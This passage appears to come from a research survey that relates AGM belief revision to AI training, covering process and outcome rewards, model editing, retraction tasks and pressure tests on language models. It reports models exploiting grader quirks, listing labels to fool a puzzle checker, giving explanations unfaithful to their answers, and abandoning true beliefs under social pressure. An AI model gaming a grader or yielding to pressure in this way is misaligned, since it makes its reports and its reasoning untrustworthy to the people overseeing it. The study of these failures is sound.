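Chang and Geng argue that process reward models check only whether steps are consistent with each other, so they cannot detect when a model mistakes correlation for causation. This claim is too strong, since a process reward model could learn to detect any fault marked in its training labels. But labels from arithmetic and algebra would not teach it to check a causal claim about a loading dock.

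A grader's mistakes matter more once a model trains against it. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models can exploit systematic quirks in a process grader to raise their scores without reasoning any better. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) notes that a fixed grader also often fails to keep up with changes in how the model reasons during training.

The other obstacle is the amount of work needed to grade reasoning steps. A program can check a numerical answer almost effortlessly, whereas Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels and discarded about a quarter of them. Mang and colleagues reduced the work by having a strong model write one marking scheme per problem. They estimate that grading every step directly would have taken about 200 calls to that model per problem instead of one.

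### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A process reward grades the model's written reasoning, which may not have determined its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting the reasoning short at different points and making the model answer immediately. If the final answer is already as likely after a few words as after the whole text, the rest did not affect it. They also tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

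One study trained a small model on outcomes in 40 kinds of puzzle. The written reasoning came to have less influence on the answer in 19 of them, and in 17 it became less sufficient for a reader to work out the answer. On puzzles where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. *RFEval* (2026) likewise finds that this kind of training can make reasoning less faithful, so that correct answers come with incoherent explanations.

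For such puzzles, penalizing flaws in the written steps might improve only the explanation, as with a robot that records one argument and acts on another. The low scores show that the text is poor evidence about the hidden process, not that the process is unsound. Newer models also solve more problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a grader less to check.

Yu and colleagues found two partial remedies. Training the model on a few dozen expert explanations before the outcome training made its reasoning more influential and easier to follow. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both, without reducing accuracy.

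### When outcome reward is enough

Outcome reward fails in the warehouse because Wen and colleagues' condition that α exceeds β is not met. Avoiding red shelves works as well there as avoiding the dock, so the two probabilities are equal. Suppose instead that both colours are equally common in both places. A robot that avoids red puts half its packages by the dock and saves only six in ten, while one that avoids the dock still saves nine. Outcome reward would then favour the true theory without anyone grading the robot's reasoning.

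The same remedy has worked for language models. In one set of logic puzzles, the task is to find a general rule that explains some labelled examples. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how models trained on outcomes often list the label of each example instead, which a simple checker accepts. In the tests in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models without outcome training never took such shortcuts. The researchers then also checked each answer on an equivalent version of the puzzle, where a real rule still works but a list of labels fails, and this removed the incentive to cheat.

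This can work with imperfect tests, but their errors must not all favour the same shortcut. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two bodies of evidence that seem to conflict. In one, outcome training still works with up to 20 per cent noise in the checker. In the other, systematic errors slow or ruin training, and models learn to exploit them. The kind of error may explain much of the difference, because random mistakes reward all wrong answers about equally, while a systematic mistake rewards the same wrong method every time.

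If a shortcut passes every test, more tests of the same kind will not expose it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that it can be impossible to tell which accepted answers are correct, even from the complete record of training. Similarly, an agent cannot use outcomes to choose between theories that predict the same ones, and Chang and Geng's separation theorem applies this limit to hidden common causes. Correcting the shortcut requires information that the tests leave out, such as an independent audit of some answers or a trial with a repainted shelf. A process grader can supply this only if it has information that the tests lack. A grader that had learned about warehouses from the robot's own records might approve of the robot's reasoning about red shelves.

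## Do trained systems revise beliefs as AGM describes?

The AGM postulates apply to an agent with a consistent belief set, closed under logical consequence, and an ordering that determines which beliefs it gives up. The warehouse robot has both by stipulation. A trained system has only what its designers and training gave it, such as a table of expected rewards or the weights of a neural network. Before researchers can ask whether it obeys the postulates, they have to find or build something in it that counts as a belief set.

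### Explicit beliefs beside a learned policy

The most direct approach is to give a learning agent a separate set of beliefs and revise those. *Belief revision with reinforcement learning for interactive object recognition* (Leopold, Kern-Isberner and Peters, 2008) does this with SPHINX, a program that learns to recognise objects by looking at them from different sides. SPHINX has a standard reinforcement learning table, which lists the expected total reward for each action in each situation. It also has a ranking function, Spohn's numerical version of a plausibility ordering, which ranks worlds that each combine a situation with an action.

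In each situation, the agent looks up the actions that occur in the most plausible worlds, takes the one with the highest expected reward, and then updates the table. It also counts how often each action has turned out best or poor in situations that share a feature. When a pattern seems reliable enough, the agent turns it into an if-then rule and revises the ranking function by that rule. This makes every world that breaks the rule less plausible by the smallest whole number that gets the rule accepted.

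SPHINX agents learned to recognise objects faster than agents that had only the table, but Leopold and colleagues show the size of the gain only in graphs. In another test, they started the agents with correct but wasteful rules that required them to look at an object from every side before naming it. The agents kept recognising over 99 per cent of objects while the average number of views fell from 3.28 to 1.99.

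Some rules SPHINX learned were false. One was to call an object a prism if its front view was a triangle and its side view was still unknown, even though a cone's front view is also a triangle. Another was to call anything with a complex texture a bottle. Leopold and colleagues point out that the rules are only plausible and that later revisions can cancel mistaken ones.

That depends on which actions the agent still tries. Suppose the warehouse robot worked like SPHINX, and loading a red shelf and loading a grey one both started at rank 0. After heavy losses it learns the rule "do not load red shelves", which moves loading a red shelf to rank 1. Its most plausible choices now include only grey shelves, and the published algorithm has no step for trying anything else. The robot could return to red shelves if grey ones did so badly that the table favoured red, but grey shelves at the quiet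 end do well. The robot has revised its ranking function correctly, but with a rule it learned from misleading rewards.

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, gave an agent false beliefs on purpose to see whether it could repair them. The agent collects flags in a maze and earns 100 points for each one it carries to the exit. It also has a list of which flags are in which rooms, makes a plan from the list, and receives a bonus for progress through the plan. The bonus for moving from situation s to s′ is

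F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ grows with the number of steps of the plan completed, and γ is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. A bonus of this form does not change which behaviour is best, but a wrong plan can make the agent much slower to find it. The researchers added up to eight flags that did not exist. The agent then repaired its list in three steps:

1. It kept a confidence value for each flag, based on how often it had found the flag and how often it had failed. Efthymiadis and colleagues compare this value to epistemic entrenchment.
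2. When the value fell below 0.3, the agent searched the whole room the next time it entered, and learned nothing from rewards during the search.
3. If the flag was not there, the agent deleted it from the list and made a new plan.

Within a few hundred episodes, this agent performed as well as one that had a correct list from the start. An agent that could not revise its list did worse throughout the 50,000 episodes. Efthymiadis and colleagues describe the deletion as AGM contraction, but no flag's existence depends on another's, so the postulates barely constrain the deletion, as with the arrows in the regret method.

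The agent's success came mainly from the search, which tested a belief directly instead of through rewards. These false beliefs were also easy to expose because they sent the agent to the room where it could discover the mistake. If the list left out a real flag, the agent would have no reason to look for that flag. Efthymiadis and colleagues leave incomplete knowledge to future work.

Explicit beliefs can also stop an agent from ever trying an action. In Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues' *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent crosses a grid of squares with hidden monsters, which it can smell from neighbouring squares. It records each smell, deduces which squares are safe and enters only those. This protected the agent and improved the behaviour it learned. But the deductions rely on background rules from the designers. If the designers included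 a false rule that red shelves are never safe, the agent would never load a red shelf and so never discover the error.

### Neural training described as revision

Most neural networks have no separate list of beliefs. Aravanis (2025) nevertheless argues in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that training can be described as iterated revision for one kind of network, whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1.

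| In the network | In belief revision |
|---|---|
| A pattern of inputs, such as 0, 1, 1 | A possible world |
| All the patterns to which the network answers 1 | The worlds that fit the belief set |
| One update of the weights | A revision followed by a contraction |
| A training run | A sequence of such changes |

In one example, a network learns to answer 1 when at least two of its three inputs, a, b and c, are 1. At first it answers 1 to all eight input patterns, so its belief set contains only logical truths and its accuracy is 50 per cent. Its belief set then becomes "a or b or c" (62.5 per cent), then "a or b" (75 per cent), and finally "at least two of a, b and c" (100 per cent).

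Aravanis proves that if a training run meets a certain condition, one lexicographic revision operation and one matching contraction operation can reproduce every step, and both respect the Darwiche-Pearl approach. The condition is, in effect, that the network changes its answer to each pattern at most once. Training does not guarantee this, but Aravanis reports that it often happens, and that it happened in a network that learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 100 black or white pixels. However, 100 pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so nobody could have checked them all.

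The proof takes the belief sets before and after an update and constructs sentences that lead from one to the other. These sentences describe what the update did but don't limit what it could have done. An earlier theorem by Aravanis covers every update by using cruder AGM operations that treat all disbelieved worlds as equally plausible. It therefore covers even the updates of a network trained on random labels.

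A network's beliefs can therefore change in a way that counts as rational and still be false. Training moves the network towards the labels, so false labels lead it to false beliefs. Even true labels may not be enough. If the training data contained only red shelves by the dock, labelled "fall", and grey shelves at the quiet end, labelled "no fall", a network that relied on colour would fit them perfectly. The theorem that lexicographic revision can learn everything learnable does not rule this out, because it also requires observations that would tell colour and dock apart. A network can also make errors on its own training data. In the handwriting example, the network ended with 29 of 30 images right but still classified one 0 as a 1.

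The belief set in this account is also unusual because it defines a category and makes no claim about the world. A network trained to recognise the digit 1, for example, "believes" a sentence that describes every image it would classify as a 1.

### What should change when someone edits a fact?

A language model's weights contain much of what it can state about the world. *Model editing* changes individual facts by adjusting those weights, usually by training the model to give a new answer to one prompt. Researchers then check whether the model's answers about related facts change as they should and its other answers stay the same. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that model editing is belief revision and list twelve unsolved problems with it.

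Several of the problems concern what the right result would be. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or neither. Under AGM, the model's plausibility ordering would settle this, but nobody knows what that ordering is. The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs. For instance, how strongly seeing a green apple supports "all ravens are black" depends on how many unseen objects one thinks there are. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its conclusions. Edits also come without a source or supporting evidence, and AGM leaves these out too.

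A language model also may not have beliefs to revise. It may express the beliefs of different characters in different contexts, which would make it unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Even if a model had learned a way to revise its beliefs, there is no obvious reason why training it on a single sentence would use that method instead of just replacing one answer with another.

Hase and colleagues measured how far an edited language model departs from Bayesian belief revision. They trained the model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate exactly how probable each related fact should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones, and its new beliefs were often inconsistent with its other beliefs. Hase and colleagues chose a Bayesian standard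 because AGM deals only with full belief. A model that accepts a new fact but not its logical consequences also fails AGM's standard, which requires a belief set to contain all its logical consequences.

### Withdrawing a reason but not the conclusion

A person can also change what a model accepts by talking to it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested what happens when a user withdraws evidence. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one version, candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and the user says that B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws that statement and asks again. The correct answer is still B, who has the highest score. In other versions, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

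Park and colleagues ran this task and three existing reasoning tests on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered either directly or after writing a short explanation.

| Test | Should stay: direct | Should change: direct | Should stay: explained | Should change: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI (keeping track of events) | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
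| FOLIO (logic) | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The first row is the easiest to interpret because every model chose the right candidate before the withdrawal. Afterwards, more than half of the direct answers that should have stayed the same became wrong. The logic tests are harder to interpret because the models initially answered only 63.1 per cent of the FOLIO questions and 52.7 per cent of the ProofWriter questions correctly. The models also differed greatly. When answering directly, Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate 17.1 per cent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B kept it 91.1 per cent of the time.

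A truth maintenance system would handle the first task easily, because the scores give B a second justification. An AGM agent that gave up only the sentence about priority would too, since B still follows from the rule and the scores. Some of the models' explanations show a stranger mistake than giving up too many beliefs. After the user withdrew the claim that a candidate had priority, the model excluded that candidate and chose between the other two. Even learning that B did *not* have priority would not justify excluding it.

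Telling the models to judge independently, without assuming that the answer should change, raised the share of answers they rightly kept by 9.4 percentage points on the candidate task, but by only 1.8 points on average across the four tests. This does not support the idea that the models changed their answers because they took the withdrawn premise and repeated question as a hint that a different answer was expected. Training five of the models on examples from a test raised the share by 31.5 to 53.2 points, but training on the candidate task alone raised it by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other tests. Park and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models learned to re-examine the evidence or only learned the pattern of each test.

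### Do any beliefs resist pressure?

An entrenchment ordering should protect some beliefs better than others. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this by trying to talk 16 language models out of five well-established beliefs. They told the models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They pressed these claims without evidence, by appealing to friendship and trust, exploiting the models' earlier concessions, and arguing that a system trained on data it cannot check has no right to be certain.

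All the models rejected the false claims at first but eventually gave way. The eight models tested in October 2025 usually did so within three to eight turns, often in response to appeals to friendship. Some of the eight tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals and gave way only after longer arguments about the limits of their knowledge and criticism of how they were arguing.

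Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it suspended judgement or declared the Earth flat in even one of five runs, which is a lenient criterion. They do not report how often each outcome occurred, and they did not try the same arguments on people. They also describe the procedure inconsistently, saying in one place that each conversation ended when the model gave way and in another that it always continued for 20 turns. The results show that the beliefs can be dislodged, but they do not establish how easily.

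AGM makes every belief revisable except logical truths, so an agent may give up the belief that the Earth is round. Whether AGM permits what these models did depends on the input. If a model accepts "the Earth is flat" as its input, the success postulate requires it to believe that. But if the input is "I cannot check my training data", which is compatible with a round Earth, the vacuity postulate requires the model to keep its belief. One could reply, following Pollock, that doubts about a source can undercut a belief without contradicting it. That might justify suspending judgement, but not asserting that the Earth is flat.

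The change over the course of a conversation is harder to reconcile with a stable ordering. When a belief about the Earth conflicts with a wish to agree with the user, an agent with such an ordering should resolve the conflict the same way each time. But the models first kept the belief and later gave it up, without learning anything about the Earth in between. Sokol and colleagues suggest that the models held a belief for as long as they could answer the latest objection. Models' reactions to being asked "Are you sure?" have also been changeable.

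### Weights, conversations and external stores

A model that readily accepts a correction in conversation can still repeat the error in the next one, because its weights stay the same. An agent's beliefs may be distributed across its explicit memory, retrieved documents, summaries and weights, which *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) identifies as a difficulty for AGM. AGM's assumptions fail differently in each of these places.

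| Where the belief is | Closure | Consistency | Stable ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An edited fact often does not carry over to related ones. | The model may express different beliefs in different contexts. | Nobody can read one off, and edits do not consult one. |
| Conversation | Models miss conclusions that still follow from the remaining evidence. | Withdrawn statements stay in the text beside their withdrawal. | Pressure without new evidence can reverse what a model protects. |
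| External store | The store contains only what the agent has written down or derived. | A program can block direct conflicts, but may miss ones in different words. | The agent can store one as numbers, but the numbers may be poor guides. |

An external store comes closest to what AGM requires, because it works like a belief base that people can inspect. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) paired such a store with a small language model whose weights were fixed. Each entry has a subject, an attribute, a value, a source and a confidence. When a user corrects an entry, the program accepts the correction if the old value's confidence is below 0.75 or if a separate collection of documents supports the new value. Otherwise it keeps the old value and logs the refusal.

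Cochinescu says that AGM is "cited as lineage, not implemented logic", and the success postulate fails by design. The program is meant to resist false corrections, and it accepted only 15 per cent of those that challenged a stored belief, but it also accepted only 44 per cent of the true ones. A robot with this belief store and high confidence in its rule about red shelves would reject a worker's correct report unless its documents agreed with the report.

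Such a rule depends on the quality of its confidence values. When Cochinescu's program based its expressions of confidence on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, confident answers were slightly less likely to be correct than doubtful ones. Measuring how consistently the model gave the same answer worked better. A store that used the word probabilities as its entrenchment ordering would tend to keep its errors when revising beliefs.

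Stores can also record which memories depend on which. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for an agent's memories, and *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) uses links between memories to carry a change in one through to those that depend on it. Doyle's programs received these links from the reasoning program that drew each inference. In *PACMI*, the memories are in ordinary language, so a language model has to infer how new evidence bears on them. If the model failed to infer that a report about lorries at the dock undermines a memory about red shelves, the system would leave that memory in place.

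Correcting an entry in the store does not change the language model's weights. Cochinescu's program searches the store first and queries the model only if it finds no answer there. If a worker got the entry about red shelves corrected, the program would answer questions about red shelves correctly. But if someone asked which colour to paint new shelves, the program might find no entry and use the model's answer, and the model could still associate red with falling packages.
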